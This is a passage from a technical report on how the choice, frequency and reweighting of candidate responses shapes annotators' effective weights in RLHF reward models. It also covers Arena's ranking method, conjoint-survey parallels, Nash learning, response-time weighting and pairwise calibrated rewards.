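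No published study appears to keep the same human annotators, change only how the developer samples responses, and measure how each group's effective weight changes. The learning test with simulated annotators comes closest. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measures results by group and compares two ways of choosing which pairs people see. But its human data are ratings of a fixed set of four coffees, so the study can't show what happens when the responses come from a different source.

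Researchers could run a partial test on existing data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that PRISM has a rating for every response, whereas Community Alignment records only the favourite of four. A researcher could remove some models' responses from PRISM, keep the ratings of the rest and refit the reward model. But PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so a group could gain or lose weight because of its topics. Community Alignment has shared prompts, but removing a response also discards the votes of everyone who chose it, and those people may mostly belong to one group.

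A direct test would need new votes. Researchers could take 200 prompts and build three pools of responses for each, one with ordinary samples from a single model, one with samples from several models, and one with negatively correlated samples. For each prompt, they would also write a test pair of responses that express different values, and keep it out of training. The same people, drawn equally from two groups, would judge pairs from all three pools and the test pairs, without knowing where each pair came from.

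The researchers would then fit one pooled reward model for each pool, with equal numbers of votes from the two groups. For every test pair, they would compare the model's margin with each group's own gap, estimated from its votes on that pair:

margin ≈ w_1·gap_1 + w_2·gap_2.

The ratio w_1/w_2 estimates the first group's effective weight relative to the second's. Any difference in how consistently the groups choose would affect all three ratios equally, so we could compare the ratios even without a common unit. If the ratio were twice as high with negatively correlated samples as with ordinary ones, changing the pool would have doubled the first group's relative weight.

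Some change would occur by chance. The researchers could measure how much by repeating the training several times and running the same analysis on two randomly formed groups.

The experiment would be feasible, needing 80,000 votes in total, about a third of the size of Community Alignment. The test would take 20,000 votes, with 50 from each group on each pair, and training on each pool would take another 20,000. The standard error of a group's vote share on a test pair would then be at most about 7 percentage points. The prompts should include the political and religious subjects that Community Alignment's shared prompts mostly leave out, because a test limited to everyday requests could easily find no effect and miss the cases that matter most.

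## Random, reweighted and fixed candidate pools

A developer who doesn't want to decide whose preferences count more could try to make the candidate pool less arbitrary by drawing comparison pairs at random, reweighting the votes to approximate those another pool would have produced, or showing everyone the same fixed responses. Each method corrects a fault in preference data, but the pool still sets each annotator's weight.

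### Random pairs with recorded probabilities

Random sampling prevents systematic differences in what annotators see. In the running example, A values y1, y2 and y3 at 6, 1 and 4, and B values them at 3, 9 and 4. Suppose each annotator judges a single pair many times. If A judges y1 against y3 and B judges y2 against y3, a pooled model puts y2 above y1 by 3. If they swap pairs, it puts y1 above y2 by 2. When pairs are assigned at random, with the same probabilities for both annotators, such lopsided data become very unlikely as votes accumulate.

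Drawing the two responses independently also restores the conditions for the Borda result, which do not hold under unequal pairing. If the developer records the probability of each pair and who cast each vote, anyone with the data can calculate how far each group moved the ranking. With y1, y2 and y3 equally frequent, A's half of the votes moves the Borda margin 30.3 points towards y1, and B's half moves it 28.7 points towards y2. This calculation needs only each group's win rates, but expressing the result as a weight per unit of utility still requires a common unit.

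Random sampling needs more votes than adaptive sampling, but the difference may be small. *Chatbot Arena* compares it with a rule that favors the pairs expected to reduce uncertainty the most. In simulations, random sampling needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates between models to a set precision, and the adaptive rule needed 4,400. For Bradley–Terry scores, the figures were 17,200 and 16,400, a difference of 5%. The simulated votes all came from a single set of scores, so the test doesn't show how the two methods compare when voters disagree.

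Random sampling still can't add a kind of response that no model wrote.

### Reweighting votes to imitate another pool

Once the probabilities are on record, an analyst can estimate what a different pool would have given. Let ν(x, y) be the actual frequency of a comparison pair and ν*(x, y) its frequency in the target pool. Each vote on that pair gets the weight

ν*(x, y) / ν(x, y),

and the fitted scores maximize

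Σ [ν*(x, y) / ν(x, y)]·log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where the sum runs over all the votes and x and y are the two responses in each one. The method is called inverse-probability weighting. If a pair had a 10% chance of appearing and would have a 20% chance in the target pool, each vote on it counts double. On average, the pair then contributes as much to the sum as it would have in the target pool.

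*Chatbot Arena* uses the same idea to estimate the win rate for each pair of models. It divides each vote on the pair by the probability that the site would show that pair at that moment, counts votes on other pairs as zero, and averages over all the votes. The estimate is correct on average even if the site changes the probabilities in response to earlier votes. If some annotators are more likely than others to see a pair, the analyst has to divide each vote by that annotator's own probability of seeing it.

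Reweighting requires that every pair in the target pool had a positive chance of appearing in the original data, and in practice a chance well above zero. If each annotator judged only answers to their own prompts, reweighting can't show how they would have judged answers to another annotator's prompts.

Even when the condition holds, reweighting makes the estimates less precise because they depend more heavily on a few votes on rare pairs. Suppose 92% of the comparisons show y1 with y2, 4% show y1 with y3, and 4% show y2 with y3, which is roughly what independent draws give when y3 makes up 2% of the pool. The fitted model puts y2 narrowly first. To imitate a pool in which the three pairs are equally frequent, the analyst has to give each vote on a rare pair 23 times the weight of a vote on the common pair.

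The reweighted fit puts y1 first, as an equal pool would, but it needs about 14,400 votes for a 95% chance of getting this order right. If the developer had shown the three pairs equally often from the start, about 4,800 votes would have been enough. Capping the largest weights reduces the variance, but the result then no longer matches the target pool exactly.

Reweighting replaces one candidate pool with another, so someone has to choose the target pool. It doesn't change who voted or how they voted, and strong preferences still saturate.

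### How Arena ranks models now

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) had collected more than 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Its 2024 method was designed to target a uniform distribution over pairs of models. Under this distribution, each model faces every other model equally often, so the reweighted scores rank models by their average win rate against the others, which is a Borda ranking with equal weight on every model.

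New models start with few votes, and retired ones can't collect more. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site introduced an improved reweighting scheme in July 2025 that weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. The change widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. The site later began reporting a rank spread beside each model's raw rank to show this uncertainty.

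The rules for choosing pairs have changed too. Under an earlier LMArena policy, a model appeared more often if its score was high or uncertain. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, publicly available models' chances of being chosen are "typically uniform", but higher for new or leading models. According to both policies, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site sets these chances.

The claim is reasonable for pairs that could have appeared, but reweighting cannot recover the win rate between a model that Arena retired in 2024 and one released in 2026, because the two never faced each other. Battles against retired models still help determine the scores of current ones, and the Bradley–Terry model estimates the missing results from other pairs. When voters disagree, these estimates can depend on which pairs are missing, as in the earlier example where leaving out different pairs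 changed the winner.

Weighting by pair also doesn't keep the voters and prompts the same. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles. The prompts in these chats are longer and harder than in other battles, and more of them involve coding. Arena corrected the new votes for bias towards the model on the left and towards models from the same organization as the earlier replies. If people who ask for help with code have different tastes from other users, the change has probably given them more weight in the overall ranking.

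Since September 2025 Arena has also removed users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. The original test in *Chatbot Arena* compared each user's votes with other people's votes on the same pairs. It was meant to catch people who repeatedly paste in the same meaningless prompt, but such a test could also remove a sincere voter with unusual tastes.

### Why a uniform pool isn't neutral

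In the running example, giving every response the same frequency selects the response with the second-highest average utility, even though equal frequency seems neutral. The win rates below use the original utilities from Shirali and colleagues, and each annotator casts half the votes.

| Response | Against y1 | Against y2 | Against y3 | Borda score | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 50% | 49.8% | 57.5% | 0.524 | 4.5 |
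| y2 | 50.2% | 50% | 52.0% | 0.507 | 5 |
| y3 | 42.5% | 48.0% | 50% | 0.468 | 4 |

Each Borda score is the average of the win rates in its row. As before, y1 comes first because it does better against y3.

A uniform pool of four can give the opposite result, because adding y4 (worth −4 to A and 4 to B) puts y2 first. Both pools are uniform, so the developer needs another reason to choose between them. The developer also has to decide what gets equal shares. These could go to texts, to the models that wrote them, or to regions of the response space, as in the weighted fit that Procaccia and colleagues designed for near-duplicates.

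A developer could instead look for a pool that gives the annotators equal weight per unit of utility. For the choice between y1 and y2, a pool with about 18% y4 and the rest divided equally among the other three responses does this. But for the choice between y1 and y3, the same pool gives A only 0.65 times B's weight. Finding the 18% also requires knowing everyone's utilities on a common scale, and a developer who knew those could add them up rather than adjust the pool.

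### The same problem in survey experiments

Political scientists face a similar problem in conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between two hypothetical profiles, such as candidates for office, with randomly chosen attributes. Researchers usually report the average effect of changing one attribute, such as a candidate's gender, while the other attributes vary. A candidate's chance of winning depends on the opponent and the candidate's other attributes, so the average depends on how often each profile appears.

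*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, reviewed articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% made all profiles equally likely. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for the frequencies they used. An influential 2014 paper by Jens Hainmueller and colleagues had recommended this uniform distribution unless there was a strong reason to prefer another.

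De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates. With uniform profiles, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by only 0.09 percentage points. When the researchers instead averaged over profiles resembling actual members of Congress, being a woman was a disadvantage for Republicans and an advantage for Democrats. For presidential candidates, the choice of profiles made little difference, because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other attributes.

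The experiment reveals differences between kinds of candidate that the average hides, but the average can also hide differences between voters. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) argue in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that researchers often read these averages as majority preferences, and that an average can indicate the opposite of what most voters prefer.

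A small original calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of respondents choose by party and break ties in favor of men. The other 40% choose women over men and break ties by party. Half the profiles are women, half belong to each party, and respondents flip a coin between identical profiles.

Changing a candidate from a man to a woman lowers the candidate's chance of being chosen by 25 points among the 60% and raises it by 50 points among the 40%. The average effect is therefore 5 points in favor of women, although 60% of respondents would choose the man if the candidates were otherwise the same. The majority's preference for men affects its choice only when both candidates belong to the same party.

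If 90% of the profiles belonged to one party, candidates would more often share a party, and the effect among the majority would grow to 41 points. The average would then be almost 5 points against women, although each respondent's preferences and nominal weight would be the same as before. The minority had more influence in the first design because it cared more about gender and the mix of profiles gave the majority fewer chances to act on its weaker preference.

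*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the average effect as a meaningful way to combine preferences. Real elections almost never offer two candidates who differ in only one attribute. However strong or varied voters' preferences are, the average effect gives the change in a candidate's expected vote share, which is usually what election researchers want to know.

This defense works well for elections but less well for reward models. A response's Borda score measures how often it would beat other responses from the pool, which is useful if users choose between such responses, as visitors to Arena do. Most chatbot users see one answer, and its quality matters more to them than how often it would have beaten others.

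If a developer wants a target pool, the closest equivalent to real candidates would be the answers users would otherwise get from the current model or its competitors. This pool is harder to manipulate than a handpicked one, but it would keep the gaps in what models now write, which Zhang and colleagues try to fill with negatively correlated sampling.

De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest comparing several targets when no natural one exists. They reanalyzed another experiment with three sets of profiles that gave voters a lot of information about candidates, a moderate amount or very little. A developer could likewise refit a reward model with several plausible target pools and see which prompts get a different top response. This takes no new votes if the original pool covers all the targets. The comparison would show where the choice of pool matters, though not which ranking is right.

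De la Cuesta and colleagues also found that drawing profiles from the target distribution gives more precise estimates than adjusting afterwards. A developer who knows the target should therefore sample from it and reserve reweighting for questions that come up later.

### The case for a fixed pool

A fixed pool is a set of prompts and responses that every annotator judges. It removes the chance differences in what annotators see under random sampling, which matter most when each person makes only a few choices. If two groups judge all the same pairs equally often, any difference between their win rates comes from how they vote. The shared responses can also help put separate reward models on a common scale, although the result depends heavily on the choice of responses.

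Repeated votes on the same pair also let a developer distinguish a unanimous preference from a bare majority, which is impossible with one vote per pair. With 50 votes from each group, the developer can see where the groups disagree and check whether the fitted model follows one of them.

The composition of the pool still affects the ranking. Adding y4 would change the winner from y1 to y2 even if A and B both judged every pair. Equal exposure ensures that both annotators influence the ranking through the same comparisons, but each comparison can reveal more about one annotator's preferences than about the other's.

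A fixed pool also becomes outdated. Arena added 13 models to its text leaderboard in September 2026. As models improve, nearly everyone will prefer new responses to most of those in an old pool, so comparisons between new and old responses will provide little information.

If models improve faster by some annotators' standards than by others', the annotators' relative weights change. As an extreme case, suppose annotators compare two new responses, y1 and y2, only with old ones, and all the old ones are like y4. A's preferences then saturate far more than B's, so A's weight per unit of utility on the choice between y1 and y2 is only about 1% of B's. A pool whose responses have become much worse than newer ones by only some annotators' standards therefore gives more weight to the people whom the newer models have served less well. The developer would have caused this by accident, even if it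 seems fair.

The people who judge the responses change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies rising standards among people who evaluate language models. It uses Arena because many of the models there are fixed versions that a changing public judges over many months. If standards do rise, old votes on a fixed pool will not show how people would judge the same responses today, so developers would have to repeat some comparisons even if they never replaced a response.

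Replacing part of the pool at a time would be a reasonable compromise. The remaining responses would show whether annotators' votes had changed, and refitting the model with and without the new responses would show how much they had altered the ranking.

### Who could choose it, and whether publishing it helps

Whoever picks the pool can influence the result without changing any votes. In the running example, a response worth 2 to both annotators raises A's weight to 1.61 times B's when it joins y1 and y2 in an equal pool. If y4 joins them instead, A's weight falls to 0.69 times B's. The developer is the easiest party to put in charge but has the clearest interest in the outcome. A public body or a group of companies would be more independent but would also need a defensible rule for picking the pool.

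Annotators could nominate responses, though they would have an incentive to choose strategically. If A nominates the response worth 2 and B nominates y4, an equal pool of the four responses gives A 1.03 times B's weight. The weights are nearly equal because the two nominations happen to offset each other with these utilities. A better organized group could gain an advantage, and a group that nominates nothing would depend on the responses that others nominate.

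The most promising option is probably to choose a rule for sampling responses rather than choose the responses themselves. An independent panel could fix the prompts, models, settings and number of responses before any responses are generated, then draw the pool at random. The panel could still influence the pool through its choice of models, but it could not pick out finished responses that help a particular side.

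Arena's written rules still leave it a lot of discretion. It can retire a model when there is a newer one in the same series, or when several companies offer cheaper and strictly better models, and it publishes a list of the models it has retired. Companies can also test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels before deciding which to release, and Arena shares the results with them privately. These rules have practical justifications, but each also affects which opponents a model faces.

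Published code and data make such choices easier to check. LMArena released its ranking code as a package called Arena-Rank, and Arena publishes part of its voting data, which it says lets anyone audit the leaderboard. An outsider can use the code and data to remove some models, refit the scores and see whether the order of the others changes.

To check the weights of different groups, an outsider would also need to know which votes came from the same person or group, how likely each pair was to appear, and which comparisons the operator discarded. Arena's policy describes its sampling rules in general terms without giving the probabilities. Linking votes to people could compromise their privacy, so a trusted auditor might have to do the linking with private data.

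*Chatbot Arena* warns that fixed test sets can leak into models' training data. If a developer published the pool before collecting votes, companies could also tune their models to do well against it. Publishing the rule beforehand and the responses afterwards would avoid most of this problem for the first round, but not if the developer reused the pool. Publication would still only let people see whose preferences the pool favors, without giving them any way to change it.

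### Cost and cross-prompt comparisons

A fixed pool uses many votes to learn about few responses. With one vote per pair, a developer can cover 40,000 different responses with 20,000 votes. With 100 votes per pair, the same number of votes covers 200 pairs, which is roughly every pair among four responses to each of 33 prompts, or 132 responses in total. Reward models need varied training data because they have to score text that no annotator has seen, so it would make more sense to collect most training votes on fresh responses and keep a small fixed pool for measuring the groups' weights.

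Comparing responses to different prompts would allow many more comparisons from a fixed pool. With four responses to each of 200 prompts, there are 319,600 possible pairs, but only 1,200 of them pair responses to the same prompt. The extra pairs also make scores comparable across prompts. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change the predicted votes.

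Sun and colleagues argue that such comparisons also give clearer votes, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. Under their assumptions, annotators pick the better answer about 67% of the time when the utilities of answers to the same prompt have a variance of 1 in the Bradley–Terry unit, and 84% of the time when the variance is 10.

The researchers tested cross-prompt comparisons with six language models and two of Anthropic's datasets. Existing reward models served as the annotators, and the main experiments used 40,000 comparisons. Training on cross-prompt comparisons generally produced better reward models than training on same-prompt ones. The benefit was largest when the two answers to each prompt came from the middle of a ranking of ten, and it mostly disappeared when they were the best and the worst. Pairs drawn at random from the same prompt were about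 as similar in quality as pairs from the middle, so ordinary datasets could also benefit from cross-prompt comparisons.

The experiment doesn't show what happens when people disagree, because all the votes in each dataset came from one underlying set of scores. Cross-prompt comparisons add the answers to every other prompt to the candidate pool. A's weight on the choice between two poems could then depend on how many pieces of medical advice A ranks between them. Some annotators might also judge the importance of the question instead of the quality of the answer. If they nearly always chose medical advice over poetry, those comparisons would contain almost no information about which poem they preferred. Annotators who judged only the quality of the writing would then have more weight on the choice between poems.

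## Aggregation methods that depend less on the pool

A pooled reward model depends on the candidate pool because each response's score reflects its average result against all the others. A rule that keeps each pair's result separate avoids this, since how often a pair appears then affects only how precisely the developer knows its result. But such a rule still reveals little about how strongly people feel, so other methods collect more information from annotators, such as a second vote or the time they took to choose.

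### A game between responses

The margin between responses x and y is

M(x, y) = (votes for x − votes for y) ÷ (votes on the pair).

If the developer shows the pair ten times as often, the numerator and the denominator both grow about tenfold, so the margin hardly changes.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, uses these margins as payoffs in a two-player game. Each player chooses a distribution over responses and draws one response from it, and the first player's payoff is the margin between the two responses. Because the rules treat both players alike, there is always a distribution whose average margin against any other is at least zero. Nash learning trains the language model towards that distribution, but lets the players choose only distributions close to the starting model. Without this restriction, the result is a maximal lottery, which Peter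 Fishburn studied as a voting rule in 1984.

In the running example, y2 narrowly beats both y1 and y3, so the maximal lottery always picks it, whether y3 makes up 2% of the pool or 90%. Adding y4 doesn't change this, because y2 beats y4 with 99% of the votes.

When no response beats all the others, the rule randomizes. In the earlier example of clones, most annotators prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a. The maximal lottery picks a and c 42.5% of the time each and b 15% of the time. Adding an exact copy of c would only split c's 42.5% between the two, whereas in the pooled model it moved b into first place. However, the lottery's average utility is 2.3, compared with 2.5 for a, which the pooled model ranks first without the copy.

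Under Nash learning, the other responses in the pool also don't affect an annotator's weight on a direct comparison. Between y1 and y2, annotator A always has 1.19 times annotator B's weight per unit of utility. The pooled model gives this ratio only when the pool contains just those two responses. But an annotator's influence still levels off as their preference gets stronger, and no annotator can move a margin by more than their share of the votes. Nash learning therefore comes closer to giving annotators equal total influence than to giving them equal weight per unit of utility.

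### How much average utility the rule can lose

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with unlimited votes, the distortion of Nash learning is at most

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

where β is again the largest possible utility gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. The bound holds however often each pair appears, provided that every pair appears sometimes. When β is 4.6, the bound is 2.34, compared with 5.5 for RLHF under independent sampling. It also holds when the tuned model has to stay close to its starting point, where RLHF has no comparable limit.

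The proof replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with straight lines. Put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and write U(x) for the average utility of x. For any two responses,

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ β·[L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)].

L is 1/4, the slope of the curve at zero, and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β is the slope of the line from the middle of the curve to its value at the largest possible gap. If an annotator prefers x, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so their chance of choosing x exceeds one half by at most βL times the utility gap. If they prefer y, their chance of choosing x is below one half by at least βℓ times the gap. The inequality holds in both cases because L is at least as large as ℓ and no utility is negative. Its right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so it still holds after averaging over annotators.

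The distribution that Nash learning finds wins at least half its comparisons against the distribution with the highest average utility. Putting the first in place of x and the second in place of y gives

0 ≤ L·U(Nash) − ℓ·U(best).

The best average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times the average utility that Nash learning achieves, and L/ℓ equals the bound above. The argument does not depend on how often each pair appears.

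Nash learning therefore avoids the failure in which a pool full of response c led RLHF to rank b above a. Most annotators prefer a to b when comparing them directly, and Nash learning uses that result to choose between the two even if most of the pool is c.

No rule can guarantee less distortion if each annotator makes only one comparison. Suppose 9.2% of annotators value response a at 5 and every other response at 0, in Bradley–Terry units, while everyone else values a at 0 and each other response at 0.2. Every pair then splits almost exactly 50 to 50, so the votes don't distinguish a from the other responses, even though its average utility is 2.5 times theirs. Gölz and colleagues use populations like this to prove that the bound is the best possible.

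Votes carry little information about how strongly annotators prefer a response, and this also matters in less extreme cases. In the example with short, medium and long summaries, the medium summary beats each of the others with 50.3% of the votes. The maximal lottery therefore always picks it, although it has the lowest average utility. The pooled model also ranks it first when the pool is balanced.

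### What still depends on the pool

Which responses are in the pool still matters, even when their frequencies don't. A response that no model wrote can't win. If the pool in the clone example contained only a and c, the maximal lottery would always pick c. Adding b, which most annotators like less than a, lowers c's probability to 42.5% and raises a's from zero to 42.5%.

Measuring preferences between rare responses also takes many votes. If a and b each make up 1% of the pool and the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, only 0.02% of pairs will compare a with b. Collecting 100 votes on that comparison, enough for a standard error of 5 percentage points, would take about 500,000 draws. In Gölz and colleagues' result for finite data, halving the frequency of the rarest response quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee.

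The theory covers one prompt at a time. In practice, most responses appear in only one comparison, so a neural network has to predict the margins for nearly all pairs. Its errors will probably be smallest on the kinds of pairs most common in its training data, so the result would again depend somewhat on how often each kind appears. Gölz and colleagues leave this problem out of their analysis, which is mathematical and includes no test on people's votes.

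### Two votes from the same person

Shirali and colleagues try to recover the average utility itself, which would give annotators equal weight per unit of utility. DPO treats the average annotator's chance of choosing a response as if it came from the average utility gap. When annotators disagree, the curve's flattening breaks that link. Their correction adds the next term of a Taylor expansion:

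share of votes for a ≈ σ(d) + ½·σ″(d)·V,

where d is the average utility gap between a and b, V is the variance of the gap across annotators, and σ″ is the second derivative of the curve. This second derivative is negative when d is positive, so disagreement pulls the vote towards an even split. The correction allows for that pull when estimating d.

Anonymous single votes can't determine V, because indifference and strong disagreement can produce the same split of votes. Pairs of votes from the same annotator can, because the two choices tend to be correlated when people disagree strongly. One method is to train a model to predict the probability that one person would make a given pair of choices in two comparisons. Applying the model to the same comparison twice gives the variance of annotators' choice probabilities, and dividing by the squared slope of the curve converts this into an estimate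 of V. No annotator has to answer the same question twice, as long as the model generalizes well.

In an original calculation, half the annotators favor a by 2 and half favor b by 1, so the average gap is 0.5 in favor of a. The pooled model estimates a gap of 0.30, while the corrected fit, starting from equal scores, settles at 0.51, very close to the average. With the gaps of 5 and 1 from earlier sections, the average is 2. The corrected fit stops at 0.98, which is better than the pooled estimate of 0.54 but still far too low, because a short expansion doesn't approximate the curve well over gaps that large.

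Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three equally common types of user. Ordinary DPO favored a compromise between the types over responses with higher average utility. The corrected version favored the better responses, and it came even closer to the ideal policy when the correction was stronger than the theory recommends. They haven't tested the correction on real annotators, but the data would be easy to collect, since a developer only needs to record which votes came from the same person.

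### Why an exact direct method wastes votes

If every type of user votes on every pair, a direct method can find the average utility exactly. Shirali and colleagues' version keeps only the pairs on which all the types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that one type picks a over b are e raised to that type's utility gap between a and b. If the types vote independently, the odds of a unanimous vote for a rather than b are the product of these odds, which is e raised to the sum of the gaps.

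In the running example, A and B both pick y2 over y1 in 0.67% of comparisons and both pick y1 in 0.25%. The ratio is e, and its logarithm is 1, which equals B's gap of 6 in favor of y2 minus A's gap of 5 in favor of y1. The other responses in the pool don't affect this result. But the method discards the 99% of votes on this pair where A and B disagree.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of methods. Suppose there are more than three types, and a loss function depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the tuned and starting models. To find the best policy exactly, it must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and using the averages to relabel the data for DPO. However, the separate reward models must then be put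 on a common scale, which is again difficult.

The unanimous-vote method improved results with a real language model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's prompts and responses, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6%, and DPO agreed on 71.7%, up from 67.4%. But the researchers redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three types of user agreed, which gave them plenty of unanimous votes. A developer who collected one round of votes from people would have much less data to train on.

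### Response times

People often take longer to choose when they care less about the difference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate average utility without knowing who made each choice.

One method builds on the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions. An annotator's leaning starts at zero and moves randomly, but drifts towards the response they prefer at a speed v equal to the difference in utility they assign to the two responses. They choose one response when the leaning reaches b and the other when it reaches −b. The chance of choosing the preferred response is σ(2bv), so the votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Votes alone reveal only the product of b and v, but a stronger preference also produces a faster choice, so response times make it possible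 to estimate the two separately.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each vote from its response time. If votes for one response count as positive and votes for the other as negative, the average of the weighted votes gives the correct average utility gap for any mixture of annotators. The weights below were calculated for this report from their formula, with b = 1 and time scaled so that an indifferent person takes 1 unit on average.

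| Response time | Weight of the vote |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | less than 0.01 |

Developers don't know b in advance but can estimate it from how common very fast choices are. With many responses, the method assumes that each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of known features and regresses the weighted votes on the feature differences. Under these assumptions, unlimited data give the right average whatever the mix of pairs, as long as the pairs vary in every feature and don't depend on who is judging. The distortion falls to 1, below the limit for votes alone, and each annotator gets equal weight per unit of utility.

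The method gets a common unit by assuming that all annotators have the same b, or are equally cautious. A cautious person with a high b would take longer than a hasty person with the same preferences, and the method would count part of the extra time as indifference. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time, and discuss possible adjustments.

Reading time is a bigger obstacle for language models. Comparing two long answers takes minutes, mostly spent reading, and reading time depends on the text's length and the reader's speed. The response-time model can allow for time that isn't part of the decision, but a developer would have to estimate it separately for each comparison. Someone who clicked without reading would get a very large weight, and annotators who knew this could gain influence by answering quickly.

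In simulations, the response-time method's error kept falling as votes accumulated, while the error of a model fitted only to choices leveled off. Echenique and colleagues also tested both methods on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum today and $10 later. They fitted a model to each person separately, then compared the average of these models with each method's estimate from anonymous samples of the choices. With 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate pointed about 4 degrees away from that average, and the choices-only estimate about 6 or 7 degrees.

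This test used human participants, but its results favor response times only slightly, and amounts of money take just a few seconds to read. The benchmark also came from individual choice models, so the test doesn't show whether the method found the right exchange rate between people. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, although developers could easily start recording them.

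### Keeping the vote shares

A developer can also avoid combining conflicting preferences into one score. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues propose training several reward functions and giving each a share of the total weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses *a* and *b*, the share of weight on reward functions that rank *a* above *b* equals the share of annotators who prefer *a*. If 63% of annotators prefer *a*, reward functions with 63% of the weight should rank *a* above *b*.

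The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward function. The developer can show users an answer from each model, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. The method counts how many people prefer each response but not how strongly they prefer it, so it comes closer to giving each person equal total influence than to giving each unit of utility equal weight.

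Perfect calibration doesn't depend on how often a pair appears, because the shares have to match on every pair. In practice, Halpern and colleagues allow some error, which they define as the average squared difference between the two shares over pairs drawn from the starting model, so rare pairs count less. Suppose half the annotators prefer a traditional reply to a secular one, but every reward function scores the secular reply higher. The squared error on these pairs is 0.25. If they make up 7.5% of all pairs, as in the earlier estimate for ordinary samples, they add 0.019 to the average. At 30%, as with negatively correlated samples, they add 0.075, so correcting the mistake in training would reduce the average error more.

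The researchers prove that the number of reward functions needed grows only in proportion to one divided by the allowed error. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so they add reward functions one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors. They tested this with Llama-3-8B on four datasets, three of which had human votes. A set of just two to four reward functions was better calibrated than any single reward function that always predicts the majority's choice.

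That is an easy standard to beat, since a single reward function of this kind can predict only 0% or 100%. The experiments show that the method can learn from real disagreement, but they don't test whether people prefer the resulting models. The method also needs several votes on each pair, and the human datasets averaged between 3.5 and 7.6 annotators per comparison.

### Proportional representation

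Population-proportional alignment further aims for each group's preferred response to appear with a frequency equal to the group's share of the population. Anonymous pairwise votes can't guarantee this. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody ranks b first. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair again splits evenly, but a third of people rank b first. A perfectly calibrated set of reward functions could match either population, so the developer can't tell whether b should appear a third of the time or never.

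Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest collecting rankings or choices from larger sets. Asking each person for their favorite would remove this limit for the responses in the set, but adding a response could still split one group's choices without affecting another's.

Proportional answers may also serve individuals badly. If 70% of users want one reply and 30% want another, a model that always gives the first satisfies 70% of them. A model that picks replies at random in those proportions satisfies only 58%, because it often gives people the reply the other group wanted. Letting users choose avoids this loss.

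### A guarantee for every group

Developers who know something about each user can give different groups different answers, and Brodkey and colleagues extend Nash learning to do this. For every group on a list fixed in advance, their method limits how much better any single distribution of responses could do among that group's members. With enough votes, each group gets the same distortion bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response, and the model can move to it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

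Nash learning can be run separately for each group if nobody belongs to more than one. When groups overlap, training a model for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K models. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one distribution per group and give each user a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions. Each vote updates the distributions of all the voter's groups. The algorithm divides each update by the probability of showing that pair of responses, so showing some pairs more often than others doesn't bias the result.

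The method needs only one comparison per person, but it also needs everyone's group labels, both during training and when they use the model. Small groups remain harder to serve. To give a group that makes up 1% of users the same accuracy as the whole population, a developer would need about 100 times as many comparisons in total.

The researchers tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They measured how each method performed for the worst-served of six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. Average worst-group distortion was 1.08 for their method, 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. Nash learning raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several groups.

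In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in the role of 16 personas. The corresponding figures were 1.07, 1.36 and 1.74. Random choice did worse here partly because two of the six answers were wrong. Both tests used rescaled ratings as utilities, and people judged only the coffees, so there is no direct evidence yet of how the method would affect real chatbot users.

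The guarantee compares each group's result with the best that a single distribution could do for that group. This avoids trading one group's utility against another's, but it doesn't meet either standard of equal weight between groups. Within a group, strong preferences still saturate as they do in ordinary Nash learning, and people whose tastes differ from their group's get no separate protection. If everyone has to receive the same answer, as with a shared safety rule, the developer still has to decide how much each group counts.
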